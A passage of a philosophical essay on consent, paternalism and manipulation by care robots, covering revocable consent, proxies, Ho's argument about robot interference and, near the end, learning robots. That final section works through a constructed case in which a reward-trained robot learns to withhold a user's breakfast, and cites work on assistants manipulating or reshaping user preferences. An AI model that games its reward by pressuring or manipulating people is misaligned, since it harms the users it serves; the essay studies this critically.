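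The test is harder to apply to Nina. She may still want to keep her cleaners, which counts in favour of her earlier agreement. But she may also have a lasting objection to a machine correcting her manners, and she could hardly have known how strong that objection was until she lived with the rule. Somebody would have to decide which wish better expresses her values. If Nina's daughter made that decision, the daughter would have a personal stake in it.

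*Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (2005) defends these contracts differently. It argues that they protect a psychiatric patient's authenticity, which is roughly her living as the person she really is, rather than her control over herself. This defence makes the same difficulty more obvious, because the authentic Nina might be the woman she was before the stroke or, as some people in the focus groups seemed to think, the irritable one of the past two years.

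### Must consent be revocable?

Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* that consent to what other people do to our bodies must always be revocable. Her main example is Jessica, who went canyon swinging and told her boyfriend to push her off the cliff if she could not bring herself to jump. At the edge, she begged him not to. He pushed her, and afterwards she was glad. Sun thinks he still wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent before he pushed her.

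Tom Dougherty holds instead that a present refusal normally overrides earlier consent, but not if the person is too disturbed to form the refusal properly. For example, if a patient agrees to surgery without an anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop because of pain and fear, Dougherty thinks the surgeon may continue. Sun replies that pain and fear are legitimate reasons for withdrawing consent, and that people tend to underestimate both when calm.

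Nina's fury is a response to the rule, and it may be the best evidence anyone has of what living with the rule is like for her. An engineer who sided with Dougherty and dismissed her demand because she was furious would be ignoring that evidence.

The first of Sun's two arguments is that irrevocable consent requires more information than people are likely to have. A shopper can buy a sweater without much thought if the shop accepts returns, but she should be more careful if all sales are final. To give irrevocable consent, a person would need to know not only what she is agreeing to but also how she will feel and what she will value later. Nina could have read the whole manual and still not known how she would feel when the robot turned down her request for tea on a bad day.

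Sun also argues that consent protects a person's bodily integrity as well as her autonomy. Her autonomy depends on the preferences she endorses on calm reflection, whereas her bodily integrity concerns how she experiences her body at a particular moment. On this view, Jessica had no authority to take away her later self's power to protect her body, even if that self was too frightened to think clearly.

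This argument applies most directly to robots that feed, lift or hold their users, and to devices like Jane's implant. Sun does not extend it to consent about property, which she thinks can be irrevocable, as with a gift. Nina's robot does not touch her when it declines to fetch the tea, so the rule does not obviously affect her bodily integrity.

But Sun also gives a reason that does apply to Nina for setting a lower standard for withdrawing consent than for giving it. Acting on someone without valid consent is a serious wrong, while refraining from something she agreed to usually is not. If the rule is turned off when Nina is only in a bad mood, she misses a day's practice at being courteous, but if it stays on when she means what she says, she remains under pressure that she has rejected.

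### Do people want to bind themselves?

Some evidence suggests that people with bipolar disorder want to be able to bind themselves in advance. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) reports an online survey sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK in late 2017. Of the 932 respondents with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% said it was definitely (356) or probably (363) a good idea for people to want their care plans respected "even if they no longer agree" during an episode of illness.

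In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the explanations that 565 of these people gave. In this smaller group, 463 (82%) were in favour, 37 (7%) were ambivalent and 65 (12%) were against. Among those in favour, 411 (89%) said illness distorted their thinking or decisions. One who already had such an arrangement wrote that it "gives back the power to me". Of the 65 opponents, 26 believed their thinking could still be valid when they were unwell, and some objected that a mad person is still entitled to make bad decisions. Others worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the plan.

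These figures probably overstate support among people with bipolar disorder in general. Only about 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed either this survey or a parallel one for carers, and the respondents were more likely than other British people with the condition to be white, female and university-educated. The question also began with the statement that some people thought self-binding was a good idea, and it did not mention detention or forced treatment.

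Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, but very few people have completed one. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy. The expert said that just having a directive could reassure patients enough for them to continue treatment voluntarily. But interviewees also described difficulty deciding when to activate a directive, and instructions that staff could not carry out or nobody had updated. The researchers recruited the patients through professionals who worked with directives, so people with bad experiences may have been less likely to take part.

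The findings support Nina's rule much less than they support the directives. People who have been through several manic episodes know from experience what they are agreeing to prevent, and most of those in favour of the directives wanted others to overrule them because illness would impair their judgement. Nina had no experience of the robot's rule, and it is meant to change how she speaks when she is thinking clearly.

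Trust may also matter. Hindley and colleagues found that 69% of respondents both favoured self-binding and were willing to plan their care with a doctor. The odds of this were less than half as high among people who distrusted health professionals as among those who trusted them. Someone might reasonably let a psychiatrist she has known for years hold her to a plan, but not a company that can change the robot's software.

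### A switch that works, and one that works tomorrow

If Nina can turn off the rule at any time, leaving it on is some evidence that she still accepts it. That evidence is weak if she has forgotten about the switch or cannot work it, so the robot should remind her of it from time to time. If she cannot turn the rule off, it rests entirely on what she said when it was installed, which becomes a less reliable guide to her wishes over time.

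However, a switch that always works at once would be of little use to Emma if she wanted protection from her own cravings. She could choose a setting that delays any change to the whisky rule until the next morning. This would be a Ulysses contract that lasts one night. She could not undo the rule on a bad evening, but she could end the arrangement the next morning without anyone's permission. Her doctor would still need to plan the reduction with her.

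A delay would be harder to justify for Nina, because she is not trying to resist a craving. The robot could turn off the rule as soon as she asked and check the next day whether she wanted it back, in case she had only asked in a temper.

### The poll about Emma and Jack

So far, we have assumed that the person who consents is the person the robot will influence. But a relative may have bought the robot, or a hospital may have sent it home with a patient. In February 2015, Robohub published the results of the Open Roboethics Initiative's poll on whether a robot's response to its user should depend on who bought or provided it.

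Besides Emma, the poll described Jack, who is 42 and severely obese. A recent stroke has left him unable to move the right side of his body, and he needs help preparing meals. His doctor has advised a healthy diet to lower his risk of another stroke, but he tells his care robot to bring him junk food. The poll asked whether the robot should obey each patient, first if the patient owned it and then if somebody else did.

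The 325 responses followed a similar pattern for Emma and Jack. More than three-quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if somebody else owned it. Almost half of those who thought a patient's own robot should always obey thought somebody else's robot should never obey.

When the poll asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents were evenly split. They may still have been consistent, since those who changed their answers could largely have been the ones who thought ownership should matter.

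The Open Roboethics Initiative's *Should ownership influence the decision making of a care robot* invited readers of a robotics website to vote, so its respondents were not a representative sample. People who follow robotics and enjoy ethical puzzles may have unusual opinions, and few of them are likely to depend on a robot for their meals. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what the public thinks, and an even poorer guide to what people like Emma think. The shift between the two versions is somewhat more informative because the same people judged both, but another group might have cared less about ownership.

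Some respondents suggested compromises. One wanted the robot to refuse once or twice and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to go through the programming together, much as patients and clinicians prepare self-binding directives.

### User, buyer, family and clinician

The respondents who gave weight to ownership were partly right, since a clinic that lends Emma a robot can refuse to let it carry whisky. But an owner's right to decide how a robot is used does not include a right to pressure the person who lives with it, and as long as Emma has capacity, only she can consent to that pressure.

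If Louis's relatives own his robot, they can probably leave poker off it, though they should tell him before he accepts it. But paying for the robot does not entitle them to consent on his behalf to its reporting his falls, because those reports disclose information about him. If they gave him the robot as a present, they also gave up control over whether he uses it for poker. On Sun's view of gifts, they cannot withdraw that permission just because they dislike how he uses the robot.

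His relatives still have interests of their own. Millar uses the term "moral users" for everyone whose moral situation a device affects, even if they never touch it. They include Jane's partner, as well as Nina's daughter and cleaners. Designers should listen to all of them, but being affected by a robot does not give someone the authority to consent for the person it influences.

A clinician's authority is also limited. Louis's doctor can recommend fall alerts, explain the risk of going without them and decline to prescribe a robot she considers unsafe for him, but her recommendation does not count as his consent. His agreement to let the robot monitor his blood pressure also does not extend to his poker playing.

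A user who pays for a robot has not necessarily agreed to everything it does. Millar imagines Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic with a broken pelvis and arm, who rents a care robot on her healthcare team's advice so that she can leave hospital early. Within a week, the robot calculates that she has drunk too much and refuses to bring her more. She is surprised, so nobody seems to have told her about the limit. Millar suggests that a manufacturer might include such a limit to avoid liability.

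If the supplier had explained the limit while Mia was still in hospital, she could have made her own choice, though a hard one, to stay there or look for a different robot. Finding out at home, when she can barely move, gives her much less chance to refuse.

### Users without capacity

Some users lack the capacity to give or withdraw consent, so somebody else, often called a proxy, has to decide for them. A proxy may try to make the decision the user would have made herself, or may aim at whatever is best for her. These aims can conflict. If Marie had always said that she would rather sit in comfort than heal quickly, her proxy might decline the walking programme, even though her nurse thought it was best for her leg.

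Draper and Sorell think that a lack of capacity does not necessarily make it wrong for a robot to pressure someone. In their view, the requirement that she agree to the ends and means comes from respect for autonomy, and "where capacity is lacking, so too is autonomy". Whether the robot's influence is justified would then depend only on its benefits and harms. They add that the harms may be greater, because discomfort is harder to bear for someone who does not understand why it is necessary.

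A lack of capacity does not by itself show a lack of autonomy. A woman who cannot weigh the risks of an infected ulcer may still be able to decide whether to go for a walk before or after lunch. She may also have values that she can express but not apply to a complicated choice. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even when they need help to act on their values. If she is right, people who fail a test of capacity can still have autonomy that others should respect.

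The user's wishes at the time would still matter even if she had no autonomy. Suppose Marie develops dementia, and her robot limits how often it brings her drinks in order to get her walking. She no longer understands this aim and knows only that she is thirsty and the robot will not bring her a drink. Her distress is a harm in itself, and the rationing is less likely to work because she cannot connect the missing drink with her leg.

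Sun's view suggests that adding up harms and benefits would still leave something out. She describes a woman who has told her family that she would want treatment if she were ever suicidal, even against her will. During a breakdown, they commit her to a hospital, and she begs the doctors to release her. Sun accepts that the woman is not acting autonomously and that committing her does not violate her autonomy. But the people who ignore her pleas feel that they are not respecting her, and this feeling grows as she becomes more desperate. If Sun is right that consent also protects bodily integrity, their feeling is more than squeamishness, and the same concern would apply when a confused user pushes away a robot that is trying to feed or lift her.

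An earlier agreement does not settle the matter. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the values a person held before dementia should govern her treatment afterwards. Critics reply that she may now be a contented person with different concerns, to whom her old instructions mean nothing. Hindley and colleagues note the further objection that people write such instructions without having experienced dementia and are unlikely to regain capacity. The survey of people with bipolar disorder gives little support for binding Marie, because someone with that condition can recover, decide that her directive was a mistake and rewrite it, which Marie could not do. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that, under Swiss law, doctors need not follow an advance directive if they have reasonable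 doubts about whether it reflects what the patient now wants.

The literature on care robots has not resolved these disagreements. In their 2026 review of 248 publications, Leineweber and colleagues list as unsettled whether social robots should ever act without consent to protect someone, who should make decisions when people are cognitively impaired, and whose interests should take priority. They searched for publications in February and March 2023, so the list does not reflect later arguments. They also aimed to describe the debate without weighing its arguments, so a question they list as unsettled may still have better arguments on one side.

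Marie's proxy could agree to a robot that invites her to walk, keeps her company on the way and stops when she pulls back or becomes upset. If something urgent made stopping dangerous, the robot should call a person who could find out what was frightening her. There would be even less reason to make a confused user say please. Draper and Sorell point out that human carers should have to endure only so much harsh treatment, even from people who lack capacity, but that shouting does not wear down a robot.

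## Whether it matters that a machine interferes

It isn't obvious that a robot can be paternalistic or manipulate anyone. On Dworkin's definition, a paternalist believes that he is doing the other person good, and many definitions of manipulation require an intention to influence the other person. But a robot that refuses to bring Nina's tea is neither offended by her tone nor concerned for her. If a robot can be paternalistic or manipulative, its interference might be easier or harder to justify than a person's.

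### Whose interference is it?

The simplest answer is that people interfere with the user through the robot. Ghosh and colleagues accept that robots cannot form the intentions behind human paternalism. They use the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for cases where a robot takes part in an action intended to benefit the user, but she does not know the objective or does not want it. They say "mediated" because they think we should judge the robot's behaviour together with the human design process that led to it.

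This answer fits most of the cases so far. If Marie's nurse has the robot ration her drinks, the nurse holds the belief about what is good for Marie, and the robot needs no intention, just as a locked cupboard would need none. Ghosh and colleagues' definition is broader than Dworkin's, though. It would cover a robot that played cheerful music each morning to lift Marie's mood and never told her why, while Dworkin would also ask whether the music interfered with her liberty or autonomy.

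Ghosh and colleagues propose looking for paternalism in the design process and in inequalities of power between the people involved, as well as in what the robot does to the user. Before the robot in Louis's home first calls anyone about a fall, his relatives may already be paying for it, and an engineer may have decided which alerts he can turn off. Changing only the call would not change who pays for the robot or who decides which alerts Louis can turn off.

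Sometimes no person intended the particular interference. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, considers apps that work out from a user's data what would improve her health and which suggestions will get her to do it. The engineers chose the goal, but they did not choose, for example, to hide cheese recipes from a particular user on a particular day. Kühler concludes that the AI system itself is the paternalist in such a case.

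Kühler adjusts Dworkin's definition to reach this conclusion. An app behaves in a goal-oriented way, although it has no intentions. It also behaves as if it had an idea of what is good for the user, because it compares her data with a pattern that its programmers defined as healthy. It can restrict what she does if it controls devices in her home, and it can influence her decisions by leaving options out. She agreed to use the app, but not to each of these influences. Kühler compares her to someone who generally welcomes a friend's advice but could still object if the friend hid good options.

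If an insurance company required her to use the app, the company seems to be the paternalist. Kühler replies that when parents tell an older child to watch over a younger one, the parents may be paternalists, but so is the older child, who decides when to step in. This analogy overstates what the app can do, because an older child has some understanding of what it is to get hurt, can explain why he stepped in, and can tell his parents that their rules are too strict. Kühler accepts that an app cannot justify its notion of health, which its makers have to supply and defend.

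He also points out that an app cannot distinguish between health as a means and health as an end. If Marie wants her leg to heal so that she can visit a friend, a nurse who learns this might arrange a lift and worry less about the walking, while software with a daily step target would keep prompting her to meet it.

A third approach defines manipulation by how it works, without requiring anyone to have a motive. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) summarises a paper that takes this approach, *Manipulative Machines* by Jessica Pepp and colleagues. In their example, an Instagram engineer writes an algorithm to show people videos that will interest them. The algorithm learns that extremist propaganda keeps people watching, including those it disgusts, and pairs the videos with advertisements for guns. The engineer did not foresee this, but the viewers still seem to have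 been manipulated.

If manipulation did not require an intention, too much would count as manipulation. Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add that a behaviour is manipulative only if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and this tendency partly explains why the behaviour occurs. The algorithm shows the propaganda partly because it has this effect, but the effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks like his former partner.

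Suppose Marie's robot has a voice like her late husband's, and she finds herself obeying it. If the supplier picked the voice at random, it is a coincidence, like the stranger's face. If the supplier tried ten voices and kept the one that users obeyed most, the voice is manipulative on this definition, even if nobody at the company asked why it worked. That seems right. But a baby's cry also gets parents out of bed without much deliberation, and presumably exists partly for that reason. Few people would call the baby manipulative, so the definition may still need more detail about which ways of bypassing deliberation are objectionable.

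Other writers have made similar arguments. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* gives the hypothetical example of a designer who asks an automated process only for a "good" website and gets one that exploits its visitors. Klenk's indifference account can also cover such cases, because Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* interprets the purpose behind an influence as a function, which need not be anyone's conscious aim.

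One could also keep the requirement of an intention and argue that some machines meet it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer formal definitions of intention for AI agents, though they acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted and that ascribing intentions to such agents is contentious. One natural test is whether the robot would still look sad if Marie were certain to drink anyway. If it would not, then in a thin sense it looks sad in order to make her drink, though this would not show that it cares whether she does.

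The choice between these answers matters less to the user than one might expect, because calling the robot a manipulator does not give Marie anyone to complain to. Pepp and colleagues sensibly conclude that companies must take precautions before they release systems that might manipulate people, whatever their engineers intended. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly argue that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes without making the system a person or relieving people of responsibility.

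### Ho's argument that people have a reason robots lack

Ho (2022), in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, rejects what he calls the "equivalence thesis". On this view, if a robot's actions cannot be told apart from those of a good human carer, the robot may do to a user for her own good whatever a person may do. Ho's argument concerns robots that act without human supervision but have no feelings, consciousness or will. It would not apply to a robot that was a person.

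Ho begins with the familiar point that one person can have a reason to act that another lacks. If a seven-year-old boy is dangerously overweight, his mother has a reason to make him lose weight that his doctor does not have, because she is his mother. Ho thinks all people have a weaker reason of this kind to help one another, which he calls "human-relative reason". His argument can be set out as follows:

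1. People expect goodwill from one another by default, and respond to it or its absence with attitudes such as gratitude and resentment.
2. These relations give each of us some reason to show concern for a person in trouble and to help her, sometimes even against her will.
3. A robot without feelings or a will does not stand in these relations by default.
4. So a person who interferes with someone for her own good has a reason for doing so that a robot lacks.
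5. Therefore, other things equal, a robot's paternalism is harder to justify than a person's.

The idea about goodwill and resentment comes from P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Ho illustrates it with Jane, who has fallen on the stairs and is in pain. Charlie, a stranger, sees her and walks away. He may have had no duty to help, since she could get up by herself, but she has reason to resent his indifference. In another version, Charlie offers to help and Jane waves him away. Ho thinks Charlie may still express his concern and ask again.

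In Ho's main example, Tom, who is seriously ill and in great pain, has decided after careful thought to end his life. In one version, robots stop him. In the other, a passer-by called Rachel stops him after failing to talk him out of it. Ho assumes that both interventions are justified, but he finds Rachel's less awful because she acts out of care. Tom may resent her for disrespecting his decision. That resentment would have a point and might relieve some of his frustration, whereas anger at a robot would be empty because the robot has no will to object to.

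Jane's case does not give Ho enough support for his conclusion about Tom. Goodwill gives Charlie a reason to ask twice, but Ho says it would be less appropriate for Charlie to pull Jane up after she had refused. Rachel can likewise show goodwill by staying with Tom and talking to him. To justify stopping him by force, she needs another reason, such as the value of his life or doubt about whether his decision is settled. Either would also be a reason for a robot to stop him.

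The relations that Strawson described also seem to count against Rachel. Tom can resent her because she was able to respect his decision and did not. On Shiffrin's view, paternalism is insulting because someone puts her own judgement in place of yours, and a robot with no judgement of its own cannot insult Tom in this way. So Rachel has an extra reason to stop Tom because she is human, but he also has a complaint against her for the same reason, and Ho does not show that the reason outweighs the complaint. He could reply that Rachel can at least apologise and Tom can forgive her. This may be the most convincing part of his view, but being able to apologise afterwards is a weak reason for interfering.

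Whether people find it easier to be angry with a person than with a robot is partly a psychological question, and Ho's evidence, an intuition and a film, doesn't settle it. In *I, Robot*, a detective distrusts robots because one saved him from drowning instead of a girl, after calculating that his chance of survival was 45% and hers was 11%. Ho suggests that he is more frustrated because he knows the robot had no will for him to resent. The Dutch carer who thought Nina's robot would be ideal for getting rid of aggression expected the opposite, but that was also a guess.

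Ho's conclusion is modest, because other considerations can outweigh the human-relative reason. In the abstract of a talk, *Don't Save Me, Let Me Die!*, Ho makes the much stronger claim that it is "morally wrong and psychologically unacceptable" for robots to interfere with our autonomy. The argument about Tom cannot support that claim, because it leaves open that the robots may be justified in stopping him.

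### Can a robot blame anyone?

Ho has a separate argument about blame. In T. M. Scanlon's account, you blame someone when you judge that his action shows something about him that damages your relationship with him, and you come to understand the relationship differently. This explains why some blame is meddling. If Will and his wife are arguing in a shopping centre about an expensive purchase, and a stranger tells Will to listen to his wife, he can fairly tell the stranger that it is none of her business. But she may complain about the noise if their arguing disturbs her.

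Suppose a robot on an errand for its owner tells the couple to be quiet. They have not disrespected the robot, because it is not a person, and they have no relationship with it to damage. Ho concludes that a robot's blame is always meddling. This is a reason not to use robots to blame people, although other reasons may outweigh it.

The argument is a good one against the ACCOMPANY robot's annoyed face, because the face presents Nina's rudeness as an offence against the robot when there has been no such offence. But a robot can criticise someone without pretending to be the injured party. A library's "Quiet please" sign does not meddle, because it passes on a request from people entitled to make it. Similarly, Nina's robot could tell her that the way she spoke on Tuesday upset her daughter, provided her daughter had asked it to. The complaint would then be her daughter's, though Nina might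 still prefer to hear it from her in person.

### Relationships with robots, and through them

One objection to Ho is that people can form relationships with non-persons such as pets. Ho replies that a dog has emotions and can be loyal, so gratitude towards it makes some sense. He accepts that a robot's owner may choose to treat it as a companion, which he compares to adopting a child. But that relationship exists because the owner chose it, whereas people owe each other some concern without choosing to. He adds that an owner who makes this choice is willing to let the robot interfere, so its interference is not paternalism.

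The last step does not follow. Marie might grow fond of her robot, talk to it every evening and still be furious when it rations her drinks. Someone can be fond of a robot, just as they can of a relative, without agreeing to everything it does to them.

A more important objection for assistive robots is that the people who deploy a robot may care about its user, and the robot may simply be their way of acting on that care, so the only paternalism is human. Ho agrees that our gratitude and resentment should go to these people, but he thinks it still matters that they use a robot. He imagines a father who buys the best available care robot to bring up his daughter. However lovingly the robot behaves, she could reasonably feel that her father does not love her enough, since he could have spent the time with her himself.

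This applies to Nina better than the story about Tom does, because somebody chose her robot's rule. If it was her daughter, Nina has a person to resent, argue with and perhaps forgive. But her daughter has also left a difficult conversation to a machine, which Nina may take as a further slight. This reasoning doesn't count against every delegation. A nurse who visits once a week cannot remind Marie about her antibiotic every evening, so Marie would have to be very sensitive to take the robot's reminder as a sign that the nurse did not care.

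### Nina's cleaner and Nina's robot

A cleaner would be justified in walking out to protect herself from Nina's shouting, whether or not that was good for Nina. In the ACCOMPANY focus groups, an older British participant described a neighbour who was rude to her carers, "so they left" (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, 2014, *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People*). Self-protection can't justify the robot's refusal, because shouting doesn't hurt it.

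This removes only one of the reasons for the refusal. Nina might keep her next cleaner if she got used to asking politely, her daughter might have easier visits, and Nina might have accepted the rule as part of a plan. None of these reasons requires the robot to have feelings. In Draper and Sorell's comparison with physiotherapy, a human carer's authority comes from a role and the patient's consent, and a robot could work under both. That authority doesn't usually come from the general goodwill that Ho describes.

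But the cleaner's reason was especially strong because it did not depend on changing Nina. The benefits to Nina and her daughter depend on whether politeness to a machine carries over to people. That is doubtful. Nina is already polite to her friends and rude to her daughter, which suggests that she adjusts her manners to her company. Her agreement to the plan counts only until she withdraws it. If she withdrew it and her politeness to the robot did not carry over, a cleaner could still leave, but the robot's owner would have no good reason to withhold the tea.

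Being courteous might be good for Nina in itself. Ho notes that if acting morally is part of a good life, then preventing a person from doing wrong is a form of paternalism. But the rule is about how Nina speaks to the robot, and it is hard to see whom she wrongs by being rude to it. It would make more sense for the robot to respond to how she treats the cleaner, who can be hurt.

### Fatigue, spite and embarrassment

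Ho compares robots with people who interfere out of care, but real carers are sometimes tired, resentful or in a hurry. A French relative in the focus groups said that a robot could work ten hours a day and that this "doesn't bother it". A carer might snap at Marie the fifth time she refuses to walk, whereas a robot could make its fifth suggestion as calmly as its first. But a person eventually gives up, which gives Marie some protection, while a robot can keep suggesting a walk until she gives in.

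A robot without feelings also cannot be spiteful. A carer whom Nina has insulted might make the tea slowly to get even, and tell herself that she is teaching Nina manners. The person who sets the robot's rules might disguise revenge in the same way, but those rules can be written down for someone else to check, which is rarely possible with a carer's moods.

Ho allows that a robot may be the better choice when it is more capable or the task is dangerous, but he thinks these reasons depend on the situation, whereas human-relative reason is general. However, every robot of the kind he describes is free from fatigue and spite, so this difference is general too. If it is a reason to prefer robots, Ho is still right that it matters who interferes, but the difference may often favour the machine.

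Some people may also prefer not to have a human witness. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) describes a scenario in which Frank, who is 89 and frail, would rather have a robot than neighbours or carers, whom he finds intrusive and interfering. Frank is invented, so the scenario doesn't show how common this preference is, but it is easy to see why someone who needs reminding to wash or change his clothes might share it. The robot no longer spares him a human witness if it passes on what it records. Older participants in the focus groups were mostly relaxed about professionals seeing such information, and more divided about relatives.

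The participants generally thought it acceptable to persuade Frank by "fair means or foul" to try an online fishing forum, for instance by having his daughter explore it in front of him "accidentally-on-purpose". But they regarded persuading and cajoling as human skills, and doubted that robots could replace people in this respect. A French paid carer thought that carers differed from machines because they could encourage someone and explain again and again why she had to get up and walk. A British relative said that a person would have to show Marie what to do and see whether she could do it.

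These doubts are mostly about what robots can do, and software has become much better at conversation since the ACCOMPANY project ended in 2014, so a robot might now explain things to Marie patiently and well. Ho's objection would remain however well a robot talked, because it concerns what a robot is. A robot could tell Frank that his daughter is worried about him being lonely, but it could not worry about him itself. When she nags him about the forum, he can see that she is worried, and this may be a better reason to try it than anything she says about fishing.

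The last advantage is consistency, though it also has drawbacks. Nina can learn a fixed rule and does not have to guess the robot's mood. But a cleaner who knew that Nina's friend had died that morning would probably bring the tea however she asked for it, while a robot would do so only if someone had foreseen such a day or given it the means to recognise one. A manufacturer that installs an overbearing rule in a thousand robots also repeats the mistake in a thousand homes, whereas an overbearing carer affects only the few people she looks after.

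## Robots that learn which influence works

Nina can ask whoever wrote her robot's rule to defend or remove it. But a robot that learns from experience could start refusing her requests without anyone having written such a rule. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training robots and other software, the system tries different actions, receives a numerical score for the results and learns to repeat the actions that scored well. If pressuring the user scores well, the system will repeat that too.

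### A robot scored on exercise

In the following constructed example, Marie's robot has to get her to do her leg exercises every morning. It scores 1 point for each day she does them and 0 for each day she does not. Every morning it goes through the same steps:

1. It observes the situation, such as how long Marie has been sitting and whether she exercised yesterday.
2. It chooses one of three actions. It can remind her, show a sad face or put off her requests until later. The designers included the delay only so that the robot could charge its battery.
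3. It detects whether she exercises, and receives its score.
4. It updates its estimate of how well that action works. The next day it will usually choose the action with the highest estimate, but now and then it tries another in case the estimate is wrong.

Suppose Marie exercises on 50% of the days when the robot reminds her, 70% of the days when it looks sad and 85% of the days when it withholds help, perhaps because she is already up from fetching her own breakfast. After trying each action 20 times, the robot will have recorded about 10, 14 and 17 days of exercise. It will then put off her requests almost every morning, whether or not its battery is low.

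The designers scored Marie's robot only on exercise, so her hunger and annoyance don't affect its score. Nobody decided to make her wait for her breakfast, and the software needs no concept of pressure or punishment to do it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes a system's incentive to manipulate people from its intent, and holds that the incentive exists if manipulating them would raise the system's reward in training. On that account, Marie's robot had an incentive to pressure her before it had tried anything, and the designers could have foreseen the problem.

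### Charging the robot for refusals

The designers could subtract a penalty from the score for each unwanted refusal. If the robot refuses one request on every day that it withholds help, its average daily score for withholding is 0.85 minus the penalty. Looking sad still scores 0.70 and reminding her 0.50.

The robot stops withholding once the penalty for it exceeds 0.15. With a penalty of 0.10, withholding still averages 0.75, so the robot continues. With a penalty of 0.20, withholding averages 0.65, so the robot switches to the sad face. It does not return to plain reminders, because the sad face works better and carries no penalty. For the robot to choose reminders, the designers would have to set penalties above 0.35 for withholding and above 0.20 for the sad face.

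Setting the penalty for withholding help means deciding how many refusals a day of exercise is worth. Compared with the sad face, withholding help gets Marie to exercise on one extra day for about every seven refusals. On Feinberg's view, no amount of exercise would give designers the right to overrule Marie's voluntary choice, even if they thought the exchange was fair. On that view, they should remove withholding help from the robot's list of actions instead of penalising it.

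The effect of a penalty also depends on how the robot recognises unwanted refusals. Suppose it applies a penalty of 0.30 only to refusals that Marie complains about. If she complains about 60% of them, withholding averages 0.67 and the robot prefers the sad face. But if she gives up hope and complains about only 10%, withholding averages 0.82, and the robot will return to withholding the next time it experiments. It would be safer to count every request that the robot could have met but didn't, whether or not Marie complains.

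### When the user adapts

Marie might also learn to ignore the sad face. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) describes how robots lose their influence in this way. Earlier methods assumed that a person would always respond the same way to the same action. For example, a self-driving car could slow down the driver behind it by moving into his lane. But after several such encounters, the driver might speed up to stop the car from merging.

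Their own method also estimates how the person's strategy will change in response to what the robot does now. They tested it with 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove a simulated car. Over more than 25 interactions, it maintained the robot's influence better than the earlier methods did.

Sagheb and colleagues want robots to regulate their influence, and warn that uncontrolled influence can harm people. But they define influence as a change in someone's behaviour that raises the robot's reward, and such a change may not be good for the person. The participants did not depend on the drone or the car for meals or other care. If similar methods worked at home, however, Marie could not count on getting used to the sad face, because the robot might learn to show it only twice a week so that it kept its effect.

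### Learning a preference and changing it

It might seem better to score the robot on how well it satisfies Marie's preferences. The difficulty is that the robot can change them.

In *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, Franklin and Ashton (2022) argue that robots which learn their users' preferences also change those preferences. A robot can learn what someone likes by asking her or watching what she does. When it adapts to her, her behaviour changes, and this helps to shape what she likes later. Franklin and Ashton think robots pose a greater risk than other technologies because people respond to robots socially. They cite a study in which people changed their answers to match those of a group of robots.

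The paper briefly argues for a position and reports no experiment of its own. It goes too far in claiming that any change in behaviour caused by a robot leads to new preferences. Nina might say please every day for a year and still hate it. The weaker claim that a robot's habits often influence its user's tastes is plausible.

A robot may steer a person even to find out what she wants. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that choose actions that lead a person into situations where her behaviour will reveal more about her goal. A care robot might do this by putting tea and juice at opposite ends of a table to see which way Marie walks. This seems harmless, but the robot is influencing her before it knows what she prefers.

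Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, argue that a system that seems to serve its users well may simply have changed what they want. Suppose Marie asks for tea on 60% of afternoons and juice on the rest. The robot predicts tea and starts bringing it before she asks. Six months later, she drinks tea on 95% of afternoons. The robot's predictions are now right 95% of the time, up from 60%, but the supplier can't tell from its records whether the robot learned her existing taste or changed it. The supplier could have the robot stop bringing tea unprompted for two weeks and see what she asks for, although a habit might last longer than the test.

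People can also come to hold a preference because someone tells them it is theirs. Ashton and Franklin cite an experiment in which researchers secretly altered participants' stated preferences, and many participants then changed their views to match the false record. A robot that told Marie "you usually like to sit down after lunch" could have a similar effect, even if it was wrong.

Not every such change is objectionable. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes from manipulation, partly by asking what the person wants. She may have preferences about which preferences to have and about how she acquires them. For example, Marie might like to become someone who enjoys walking, but object to being changed through guilt. The difference between these two kinds of preference resembles the difference between Frankfurt's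 and Christman's accounts of autonomy. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak wish to have different preferences should not automatically override a strong current preference.

They also point out that people tend to prefer activities they find easy. A robot that fetches whatever Marie asks for may therefore make her less fond of walking, because she will be out of practice. Designers cannot avoid the problem by building a robot that only obeys, since its obedience will change her preferences too. Designers still have to consider whether she would accept that change.

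### Initial, current and final preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal model of this problem. In its opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any unhealthy food she asks for in future. Later she tells it to forget this and order her some fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

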